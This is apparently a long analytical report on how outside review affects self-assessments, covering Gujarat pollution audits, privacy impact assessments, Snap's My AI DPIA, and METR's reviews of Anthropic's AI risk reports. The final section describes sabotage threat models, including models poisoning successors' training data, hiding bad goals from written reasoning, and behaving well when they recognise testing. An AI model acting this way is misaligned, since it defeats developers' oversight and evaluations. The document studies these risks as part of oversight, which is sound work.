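### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

The strongest evidence in this field comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, where highly polluting factories must submit an audit every year. An auditor visits the plant in three seasons, measures its air and water pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. Traditionally, the factory chose and paid the auditor.

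Regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) that audits in this system were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors must have been skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

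The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants over two years. At these treatment plants:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
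- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The control plants kept the old system. Towards the end, the researchers had the colleges re-check a sample of these plants too, without telling the auditors beforehand, to compare honesty in the two groups.

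In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while re-checks found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. A reading in that range shows a plant as compliant without being implausibly low.

The next table covers all the pollutants and is calculated from the researchers' estimates.

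| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Re-checks above the limit | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Auditors' readings above the limit | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Second row as a share of the first | 35% | 86% |

Under the old system, auditors reported about a third as many violations as the re-checks found, compared with 86% under the new one. The share of passing grades in their reports exceeded the share in the re-checks by 28.8 percentage points under the old system and 5.4 under the new. Some false reporting continued, and auditors under the new system still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit.

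Some audit firms worked in both the treatment and control groups at once, 15 of them in the second year, so the researchers could compare each firm's reports across the two groups. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants in the treatment group than in the control group, so the difference was not simply a result of the new system attracting more honest people.

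The factories also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The estimate depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if those readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

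#### What this means for other outsiders

Duflo and colleagues changed four things at once, and they stress that their experiment can't separate the effects. For instance, the fee nearly doubled and someone began checking the work. The results therefore don't show that having somebody else pay is enough to make an outsider report truthfully. Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus started in the second year, so the bonus probably had an effect of its own, although the researchers had not randomised its timing.

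The parts may also depend on each other. Lenient auditors will get the work if a central fund pays but the factory still chooses the auditor, and the factory can bribe an auditor assigned by the regulator if nobody checks the readings. The experiment therefore supports using three measures together: the client can't pick or dismiss the outsider, the fee covers the work, and someone checks a sample of the results.

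The Dutch and British systems each have only part of this package. Firms assessed for the British mark pay its fees, although they can't choose which report the panel reads. Public authorities fund the Dutch commission, which is reassuring when the developer is a private company. But authorities also develop projects, such as roads and dikes, and in 2016 the commission called for clearer separation of roles in those cases.

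For self-assessment, the experiment is the best evidence that outsiders can report far less than they could find, and that better incentives can close most of that gap without any extra skill from the auditors. Many of the auditors had probably never taken the readings, so they were not always hiding something they knew. Bad incentives can reduce searching as well as reporting, because an auditor who gains nothing from a true answer has little reason to look for it.

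An audit is very different from facilitation, however. The auditor measures pollution that already exists and compares it with a legal limit, and a second person can repeat the measurement within days. No such check exists for most risks a facilitated team would list. The Gujarat auditors did not draw out what the factory staff knew, and the experiment doesn't show whether they could have.

A regulator could still adopt the re-checks. It could pay a second team to assess a random fifth of projects without seeing the first team's lists, and then ask the first team to explain why it hadn't listed any serious risks that the second team found. A difference between the lists wouldn't prove dishonesty, because two careful teams can disagree about what might go wrong. But a facilitator or consultant who knew that a project might be re-checked would have less to gain from leaving out a risk the client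 disliked.

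## Privacy and data protection: surveys, interviews and single cases

Privacy assessments are closer to true self-assessment than most environmental reports, because an organisation's own staff usually do the work. But organisations seldom publish the results, so researchers can't grade large samples of them, and most have instead asked practitioners about their work.

### The state of the research

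Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, searched four scientific databases for work on how organisations use privacy assessments in practice. They found 746 records and ended up with 45 studies. Of these, 28 used qualitative methods such as interviews and case studies, and only four used surveys, including two that used both. The rest were mainly accounts of personal experience and opinion. Eleven of the 45 were chapters of a single 2012 book, and in several, companies such as Nokia, Siemens and Vodafone described their own methods.

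The reviewers also checked the quality of the research. Only ten of the 28 qualitative studies adequately described how they collected their data, and only five how they analysed it. Many left out basic facts, such as how many people they had interviewed. None of the surveys gave a margin of error, and all but one mostly questioned whoever was easy to reach. The exception heard from 17 of the EU's 27 data protection authorities, but it mainly asked for their opinions.

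This literature shows what practitioners complain about, but not how common the problems are. Their complaints cover all the reasons for missing risks discussed earlier. Some teams began an assessment knowing too little about how their own system handled data. Others overlooked situations outside normal operation, such as the police obtaining the data, or considered only the risks to the business and not those to its customers and employees. One practitioner described tension with clients over the final text, which ended with central problems being hidden from potential critics.

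Practitioners wanted independent assessors but doubted they could get them, because employees and consultants both depend on the people who pay them, and experienced assessors are hard to find. Some organisations also feared that publishing an assessment would make participants more guarded. If they are right, participants may tell a facilitator more in a private session, but the public learns less about what they said.

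### Templates, small teams and little outside help

*Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent, though rough, picture of current practice. It reports a survey with 29 usable responses, collected in March and April 2025 from people who had taken part in data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). The survey recruited through professional networks and social media, so its respondents were probably more interested in the subject than most people who have to fill in a DPIA.

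Of the participants, 90% worked from a text template, and about two thirds used a tool or template that their own organisation had developed. The researchers conclude that ad-hoc methods and "handwritten" reports dominate, meaning reports written as ordinary text documents with no standard structure for comparing them. Teams were small, and 45% had only two to four members.

Few teams had much outside help. Four of the 29 respondents said their teams included an external DPIA expert, and five said they used outside consultants to identify risks. In the terms of this comparison, the usual arrangement is a prompted self-assessment with an in-house privacy specialist on the team. About half the respondents used outside companies that process the data as a source of information when identifying risks, but only 14% included them in the team.

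The respondents were fairly satisfied with the results. Seventeen called their assessments good or very good, eleven acceptable and one poor. When asked for their biggest challenges, 23 chose the complexity of the data processing and 17 a lack of time, but only five chose identifying risks.

These answers don't show that the teams found most of the risks, because teams could not report trouble with risks they hadn't noticed. Hansen and colleagues did not examine the teams' assessments, and 29 responses are too few to show whether teams with outside help produced better assessments.

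### Experts who guess

Privacy experts themselves doubt whether involving a privacy expert would make the ratings more accurate. *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment* (Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten, 2023) reports on focus groups with practitioners before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Sixteen privacy professionals took part in January 2018. Six consultants, two data protection officers and two academics took part in November 2019, some of them for the second time.

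In 2019 the practitioners still found it hard to say how likely a privacy risk was. One consultant called the estimates "finger in the wind", and a data protection officer said they were still making educated guesses, as they had been in January 2018. The practitioners found impact easier to judge than likelihood, though people in the same room might feel very differently about, for example, a colleague learning of their heart attack.

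Several participants said the difficulty arose because they knew privacy law but had never qualified as risk assessors. One said that without such a qualification "everybody has slightly different ways of doing it". Two facilitators with the same legal knowledge might therefore lead a team to different severity ratings. An organisation that wants better ratings may need someone trained in risk assessment, or data on how often similar incidents have happened. The participants suggested that companies pool their incident records to provide this data.

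Participants were also unhappy with the available forms. A consultant who worked with schools found the UK regulator's template too basic and too manual. Some participants liked a severity scale from the National Health Service, but nobody knew of a single document that would work for everything. One consultant wanted to turn experts' knowledge into standard questions so that organisations wouldn't need a specialist at every step. If that worked, a better prompt could replace part of what a facilitator does.

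Facilitation also takes time. One data protection officer described having to explain concepts from basic principles to people with no background in the subject. Another thought that school staff would engage with an assessment if their part took 20 minutes, but would be lost if it became too complicated.

Zarrabi and colleagues list several themes that were new in 2019, including staff training and the division of responsibilities. The GDPR probably explains some of this, since it introduced new duties. But some of the participants had also changed, and one group of ten can easily discuss at length a topic that another group would never mention. No one compared the participants' guesses with what later happened, so even the claim that impact is easier to judge is based on how the task felt to them.

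### The data protection officer

The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, an adviser who monitors whether the organisation follows the law. An organisation that carries out a DPIA must seek the officer's advice.

The officer's role varies widely. Some officers act as experts on call and wait for questions. Others attend the meetings and challenge the team, much as a facilitator would, although from inside the organisation. Some end up writing the assessment themselves. Participants in the 2019 focus groups complained that colleagues expected the officer to do the whole DPIA, and one consultant recalled having to "push back" and tell them it was their own process. More than four fifths of the surveyed organisations had the officer on the DPIA team, and 45% let the officer decide whether a project needed a full assessment.

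An officer who writes the assessment will later monitor their own work. They may also have to disappoint their employer. One officer told the focus group that the job was to protect the organisation but also the people whose data it held, and described "fairly robust discussions" with the senior manager who owned the risk.

There is some indirect evidence on what officers achieve. Van Puijenbroek and Hoepman (2017) interviewed data protection officers in the Netherlands. As Iwaya and colleagues summarise that study, requiring the responsible managers to sign the report improved both their involvement and the report's quality. Zarrabi and colleagues cite the same study for its conclusion that assessments centred on the impact on the business and not on people's rights. Having an officer evidently does not guarantee that a team will look at risks from the customer's side.

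The survey can't show whether data protection officers improve DPIAs, because few of its teams lacked an officer and 11 of the 29 respondents were officers themselves, rating assessments they had probably helped to write. In the German experiment with a health app, most developers never consulted the data protection officer on call. A fairer test would have outsiders grade DPIAs written before and after organisations appointed an officer, without knowing which were which.

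### Two American agencies and the same radio tag

In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan examined what happens when a privacy officer has real power. They compared two US departments that planned to put radio tags in travel documents. A scanner can read the number or data on such a tag wirelessly. A 2002 law requires federal agencies, including both departments, to assess the privacy effects of new computer systems. The official guidance was to identify the threats, discuss alternatives and explain the final design.

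The State Department wanted to put a chip in every new American passport, storing the holder's photograph and the details from the printed page. It published a seven-paragraph privacy assessment that did not mention the chip's radio technology or identify any privacy risks.

The Department of Homeland Security planned to put tags in the forms that foreign visitors carry, as part of a border programme called US-VISIT. The tags would hold only a number, which border staff could look up in a database. The department published two assessments of the programme in 2004, of eight and 33 pages, with charts of threats and the safeguards against each.

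#### The risk that State left out

The main risk that the State Department left out of its privacy assessment was "skimming", in which a stranger with a reader secretly collects the data from a passport in someone's pocket. Internal documents, released later under freedom of information law, show that officials were discussing skimming by January 2003. But the department did not order tests of the passport's vulnerability until February 2005, after it had completed the assessment. In its proposed rule that month, it argued that the data needed no encryption because the same information was visible on the printed page. However, a stranger cannot read that page from a distance while the passport is closed.

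Outside critics then attacked the plan. The final version had shielding material in the cover, encryption, and a code that limited access to authorised readers. It launched a year late. The critics reviewed a public proposal and did not guide the department's staff, but they made the department deal with a risk its staff had already found. An adviser with access to the internal discussions might have asked why skimming wasn't in the document.

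#### Why DHS did better

At DHS, the person responsible was Nuala O'Connor Kelly, the privacy officer, a position Congress had created by law. She reported directly to the head of the department and resisted attempts to edit her office's assessments. At the State Department, the senior official for privacy was the assistant secretary for administration, who had many other duties.

Bamberger and Mulligan offer three explanations for the better assessments at DHS: Kelly's status and independence, a staff of privacy specialists spread through the department, and an outside advisory committee to which officials had to explain their decisions. The first two are plausible. But the committee can't have shaped the two assessments, because DHS didn't announce its first members until February 2005.

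Kelly was an inside author, not a facilitator, since she prepared a privacy assessment for US-VISIT herself, according to a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives. Her meetings with privacy and immigration groups were the closest thing to facilitation. Advocates raised the lack of information on how visitors could correct mistaken records, and the unclear rules on data quality and retention. Bamberger and Mulligan report that later assessments and the final design reflected issues from these meetings and from experts' comments. This suggests that outsiders can add risks to an assessment between drafts, though Bamberger and Mulligan don't trace each of these concerns into the later text.

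The departments also differed in many other ways. DHS was new and had few settled habits for a privacy officer to overcome. It was also under pressure from Congress. In December 2003 Senator Joseph Lieberman publicly criticised it for failing to produce a privacy assessment for US-VISIT, and the first one appeared within about two months. The comparison of the tags is also inexact, because both DHS assessments date from 2004 and the department's feasibility study of the tags dates from January 2005. It is therefore unclear how closely the assessments examined the tags.

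The difference in length extended beyond these two projects. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, testified that most State Department assessments were one or two pages long, while those at DHS ran to 25 to 35 pages, and called the passport assessment "woefully inadequate" (CDT, 2008). By then a less active successor had replaced Kelly, which suggests that the habit of writing long assessments outlasted her tenure. But length is a weak measure of quality, and in figures that agencies reported for 2006, DHS had no complete or current assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one.

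The case therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a privacy officer with status, staff and access to senior leaders can probably get a detailed assessment of a prominent project published. Bamberger and Mulligan call their analysis preliminary, and they relied partly on an interview with Kelly, who had reason to think well of her own office. Iwaya and colleagues also found that a 2012 chapter by Bamberger and Mulligan didn't adequately describe how they had collected or analysed their data.

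DHS dropped the tags in 2007 because they couldn't record who had left the country, which was their main purpose. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the privacy process greatly helped to expose this. It may have, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had also reported that the tags couldn't show whether the person leaving was the one who had entered.

### Five versions of Snap's assessment

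When a company revises its assessment after outside criticism, the versions can be compared more closely, because the product and much of the organisation stay the same. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated such a case at Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat. Snap launched a chatbot called My AI, which ran on OpenAI's technology, in February 2023. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) compares the first four versions of Snap's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) with the fifth.

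| Version | Date in 2023 | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 February | Three days before the launch to paying subscribers |
| Second | 13 April | Six days before the launch to all UK users |
| Third | 19 May | The day the regulator formally demanded the DPIA |
| Fourth | 26 May | The day Snap handed it over |
| Fifth | 22 November | 47 days after the regulator's preliminary notice |

In its preliminary notice of 6 October, the regulator warned Snap that it might order the company to stop processing UK users' data for My AI. It also listed the faults in the first four versions, which rated risks in single words, such as "probable" or "high", without giving reasons. This was true even of the fourth version, which Snap wrote knowing that the regulator wanted to see the document. Having a few days' notice of the regulator's scrutiny apparently changed little, whereas specific criticism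 and the threat of an order led to a thorough revision.

#### What the fifth version added

The regulator had named three risks that Snap had failed to assess: the targeting of advertisements at users aged 13 to 17, the large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as users' sexual orientation or ethnic origin, and the possibility that teenagers might not understand what the chatbot did with their data. In the fifth version, Snap assessed all three and gave reasons for its ratings.

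| Risk in the fifth version | Likelihood | Severity | Overall risk | Risk after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers see unsuitable content, including advertisements | Probable | Significant | High | Medium |
| Unsafe profiling of teenagers | Remote | Significant | Medium | Low |
| Users share sensitive data | Probable | Significant | Medium | Medium |
| Teenagers don't understand how My AI uses their data | Probable | Significant | High | Low |

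For each risk it identified, Snap now also described the safeguards it had considered and rejected. It went through the 15 principles of the regulator's code on children's services, and listed measures specifically for teenagers, such as telling the chatbot when a user was under 18 and letting parents see whether their child was using it. In the first two versions, Snap had said the risks were worse for teenagers but had offered them no extra protection.

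This is good evidence that an outsider can improve an assessment's reasoning and broaden the range of risks it covers, but weaker evidence that the outsider discovered anything. Snap had always recognised that users would share sensitive data with My AI, but had not explored the possible consequences. The company also said that its detailed risk assessments were in separate internal documents, so a risk missing from the DPIA may have been recorded elsewhere in the company.

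The fifth version also covers teenagers who become lonely through relying on the chatbot and teenagers who have it do their homework. The regulator had not named these among the missing risks, so Snap may have added them on its own. But the decision reproduces only parts of the earlier versions, and the company may already have listed these risks in the parts left out.

#### A "high" that should have been "medium"

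The most curious change was to a severity rating. All four early versions rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and recorded that Snap had accepted it. Under the GDPR, a company must consult the regulator before it starts processing if a high risk remains after its safeguards, but Snap hadn't done so.

After the preliminary notice, Snap said the rating was a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that the risk had been rated medium at meetings in February 2023, but that someone had recorded it wrongly and nobody had noticed. The regulator noted inconsistencies in Snap's account but accepted the explanation. If Snap's account is right, its staff missed an error in one of the most important lines of the document through four versions, and a facilitator who read that line aloud would probably have caught it in the first version.

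The ratings in the fifth version aren't obviously consistent either. Snap rated sensitive data as "probable" and "significant", the same as unsuitable content, but gave it a lower overall risk. Perhaps "probable" meant that users would share such data, not that harm would follow. A company also has an incentive to rate the remaining risk "medium", since a high rating would mean consulting the regulator.

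The regulator found that Snap had now considered the questions the law requires, but it did not check whether the ratings were right and said that its decision was not an endorsement of Snap's answers. For instance, it took no position on Snap's conclusion that people would be more tentative with a chatbot than with a search engine.

#### What else changed

The ICO says on its *Other decisions* page that its investigation resulted in the revised DPIA. That seems right, since Snap wrote the fifth version to answer the preliminary notice. But the ICO was an external reviewer with the power to stop the product, so we can't tell from this case what a facilitator without that power would have achieved.

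By November, Snap also had nine months more experience than in February, and a log of problems with the chatbot's answers. The product had changed, for example by accepting voice messages, and outside lawyers were representing the company. Some of the new detail might have appeared without an investigation.

Finally, like the Dutch environmental commission in its second reviews, the regulator was judging a response to its own list of faults.

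### The Dutch government as a customer

The Dutch government commissioned DPIAs of Microsoft and Google products from outside assessors, who listed high risks, and the vendors then made changes. The assessors wrote the DPIAs themselves instead of leading a Microsoft or Google team through its own assessment, so the case is weak evidence of what facilitation adds.

The assessors may have listed high risks that the vendor already knew about. A software company presumably knows a good deal about the data its products collect, and it may have judged a risky practice acceptable or seen no reason to mention it. To count the risks that only the outsiders found, researchers would need the vendor's internal assessment from before the outsiders began. The government was also a large customer that could ask for changes as a condition of buying the software. A facilitator who found the same risks without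 that leverage might have improved the document without changing the product.

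## Frontier AI risk reports before and after outside review

The Dutch government's case lacked a public record of the vendors' own findings, but there is something close to one for the AI company Anthropic. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed three assessments that Anthropic's staff had written of the company's models. METR saw unpublished internal evidence, listed the faults it found and recorded which ones a revision removed. For the two assessments from 2026, it published one review of the text as received and another that covered changes.

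These reviews are the best evidence here on how outsiders affect an AI company's risk findings, because readers can compare the same report before and after criticism. They count as external review because Anthropic had a draft before METR formally started. But METR also asked many questions along the way, and some of them worked much like a facilitator's.

METR sorted its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant issue casts real doubt on a claim without overturning that conclusion, and a critical issue would probably overturn it. METR recorded no critical issues in the three reviews. The table gives METR's totals for the pilot report and a count of the issues listed in the other reviews.

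| Anthropic's report | Significant issues | Minor issues | Anthropic's rating of the risk | METR's view of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, February 2026 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed |
| February 2026 Risk Report, section on automated research | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 | Very low | Agreed |

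### The pilot report

The pilot report covered two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and one kind of danger, sabotage. Anthropic defined sabotage as a model acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company listed nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It argued that the two models were unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide what they were doing during such tasks, and were unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next. Anthropic described the exercise as practice for when its policy would require such an argument.

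Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by its internal stress-testing team and samples of test data. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also sent a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

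Models like these write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text helps reveal bad intentions only if training hasn't taught the model to leave them out. In response to a checklist item, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

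Using the checklist alone, Anthropic reached the wrong answer about its own model, and it corrected this only after an outsider asked a follow-up question. This is a single case, but it is some of the most direct evidence that a person who questions the team can achieve more than a form. A facilitator could have asked the same question before Anthropic wrote its first draft.

METR's count of significant issues fell from six to three. METR still thought that a model might hide bad goals without writing anything about them, that the models might behave well in tests because they recognised that they were being tested, and that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. Even so, METR agreed that the risk was low.

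The totals understate how many complaints Anthropic resolved, because some of the issues in the final review were new. Anthropic also edited the report in response to its internal team's review, so METR's feedback doesn't account for all the changes. A few METR staff had commented informally on earlier drafts, so Anthropic had already received some outside help with the version that METR formally received.

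### The Opus 4.6 report

By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It had therefore promised a sabotage report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it wrote one for Opus 4.6.

METR received the unredacted text, another draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* made two main objections. Anthropic's behavioural tests might reveal little if the model could tell it was being tested, and the company had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

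METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. In its second review, METR dropped two of its eight significant issues and six of its 15 minor ones. It no longer objected that Anthropic had considered too few of the training stages at which a model could go wrong, or that the company hadn't made clear which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

Most of the six significant issues that remained were about missing or weak evidence, for example on how the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. These were harder to fix in six days than a weak argument, because they called for designing, running and analysing new experiments. One remaining issue looks easier to fix. Anthropic's conclusion in the pilot report had depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards, and METR still wanted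 that condition restored after the revision.

Anthropic also told METR in the correspondence that its own experiments on whether the model could complete suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems. These problems had probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. That seems like the right response, since an error that overstates the model's ability is still a sign of imperfect checking.

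METR agreed with Anthropic's rating in both reviews. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### The section on automated research

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered several dangers, and METR reviewed the section on automated research. The worry is that an AI able to do the work of large research teams could speed up weapons development, or AI development itself, faster than governments could respond. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe of this kind from Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model as very low. Its argument had four steps:

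1. Anthropic's staff don't believe that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to its tools.
2. Opus 4.6 therefore can't fully automate AI research.
3. AI research serves as an early indicator for other fields, so the model can't automate those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe is therefore very low.

Anthropic relied on the survey because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer measure how much more the model might do. For the review, METR received the survey questions, details of Anthropic's follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that its research was speeding up.

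#### A missing answer counted as a no

At first, 11 of the 16 participants thought it unlikely that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been judging a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

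One of the five, however, never directly answered the question again. Anthropic counted the missing reply as a no and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. The difference is only one person, but it made Anthropic's main evidence look more reassuring than it was.

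METR had discussed the same survey in March, in its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. It wrote then that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones, and complained that it lacked a detailed description of the follow-up. It caught the mistake only after Anthropic sent more information. A reviewer who sees only a company's summary can easily repeat the company's error.

#### Other faults in the survey

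Anthropic followed up only with the people who had given worrying answers. Some of the 11 others may also have misread the question, but they didn't get the same chance to reconsider. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

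A more serious problem was that the lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If the school in the earlier example asked 16 teachers whether the coach would crash, and the lowest answer they could choose was "less than 50%", all 16 might choose it. Parents still couldn't conclude that the risk was very low.

Respondents could see from the survey's title and opening lines that its purpose was to rule a higher risk level in or out. One table had questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, wording that could encourage people to understate what the model could do. METR's earlier experiments with software developers also led it to doubt that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

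METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%". These changes are easy to make, and Anthropic could have made all of them before sending out the survey if an outsider had read the questions. By the time METR saw the questions, it could only tell readers to put less weight on the answers.

#### Gaps in the argument

Even a perfect survey would not have supported Anthropic's claim that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. Anthropic had given no argument for the claim. METR thought it was probably right but wanted evidence, such as comparisons between models and human experts in several fields.

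METR also objected that an AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. If AI systems ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast, so ruling out full automation does not rule out the risk. Anthropic's argument had left out this route to harm, so the objection concerned the substance of the argument and not only the quality of the writing.

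### An inadequate report with an acceptable conclusion

METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its rating of very low risk, and said it would likely have disagreed with the rating based on the report alone. It accepted the rating because of evidence from after the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do such research, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating an important field.

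A calculation with invented numbers shows how these judgements fit together. Suppose METR had started with a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 could automate research. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the model can ÷ chance of the evidence if it can't)

If there is a 10% chance that the model can automate research, a reassuring survey result might lower that chance only to about 5.5%. This assumes the result is 95% likely if the model can't automate research but, because of the survey's faults, still 50% likely if it can. A 5.5% chance is much too high to dismiss when the outcome could be a catastrophe. Months of uneventful public use might also be 95% likely if the model can't automate research, but only 5% likely if it can. That evidence would lower the chance further, to about 0.3%.

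Anthropic published the report before those months of public use. A company deciding whether to release a model can't wait for the evidence that will show whether it was right. METR's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the same kind of report would be good enough for a more dangerous model.

The later evidence also affected how METR labelled the faults. METR defines a critical issue as one likely to change the main conclusion. Once it had other reasons to accept that conclusion, a fault in the report could not easily meet this definition. METR acknowledged that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if Anthropic's answers had been too weak. The absence of critical issues therefore doesn't show that the reasoning was nearly sound.

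METR finished two versions of this review on 27 April. The updated version accounts for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, though METR had not read a revised text. METR removed its complaint about the missing answer because it expected Anthropic to disclose that answer. It also removed a minor complaint that the report had left out the word "modest" when describing the tool improvements in the survey question. METR kept four significant issues and its judgement that the evidence was inadequate.

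### Why the ratings did not move

In all three cases, the outside reviewer found errors and weak arguments but did not change the stated level of risk. An earlier section predicted that late review would mostly improve the reasoning and the severity ratings. These cases support the prediction about reasoning but not the one about ratings.

One explanation is that Anthropic's ratings were right. Another is that labels like "very low" cover too wide a range to reflect most changes in estimated risk. If a reviewer convinced a company that a danger was ten times more likely than it had thought, say one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, both might still call it very low. Because both sides placed the risk at the bottom of the scale, these reviews can't show whether METR could persuade a company to raise a rating from moderate to high.

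The number of significant issues fell by half in the pilot report, by a quarter in the Opus 4.6 report and by a fifth in the section on automated research. However, METR, like the Dutch environmental commission, was judging responses to its own criticisms. The pilot exchange lasted about two months, while Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report within six days of receiving the draft review. More time for questions may well produce more corrections, but three cases are too few to show it, and the last two are not separate tests because they concern the same model and rely on the same survey.

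#### A reviewer without power

Almost all of this evidence comes from one reviewer, METR, and one company, Anthropic, although METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also assessed four developers. Anthropic chose to give METR access, and METR could check only part of what Anthropic told it. In the pilot, for instance, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power went into successive models.

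Anthropic also had the power to veto both 2026 reviews but did not use it. METR was free throughout to tell people that a review was under way, so the public would probably have noticed if one had never appeared. Redactions had little effect on these reviews. METR reworded one minor issue in the Opus 4.6 reviews to reveal less about the model's training, and said that none of its main conclusions depended on the removed information.

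In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the company. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

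Anthropic's policy is looser. It prohibits formal reviewers and their superiors from having a financial interest in the company, or family members, partners or housemates who work there, but it allows ordinary friendships. Friendship could unintentionally make a reviewer gentler, and nothing in the three reviews can rule that out.

METR nevertheless said publicly, in its review of the section on automated research, that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which is hard to explain if METR mainly wanted to please the company. But METR still accepted Anthropic's rating, which made the criticism easier for the company to tolerate. Nobody yet knows what would have happened to the review if METR had rated the risk as high.

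### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, before any outside review of it had appeared. Under the company's policy, a full review is compulsory only if the report both covers a model that Anthropic has concluded can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. A company that underrates its model's capabilities would therefore also avoid the compulsory review.

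The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request a review since April 2026. It had not done so for this report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report is the closest example of unaided self-assessment in this series, but it is not a pure one because outsiders may have seen drafts. Under its policy, Anthropic will usually ask trusted experts for comments.

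This time Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The rating had stayed the same after outside review, and changed because of real incidents and a dispute among senior staff.

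That doesn't mean unreviewed reports are better. The models were stronger by August, and three rounds of criticism from METR may have made Anthropic's writers more cautious.

#### A risk missing from February

Anthropic also corrected its February report. For about 11 months, filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Around 50,000 people had access, and The Next Web put the total at about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched for misuse and found none that was clearly concerning. In February, the company had not considered these platforms a source of risk. It has now raised its rating of the danger its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low".

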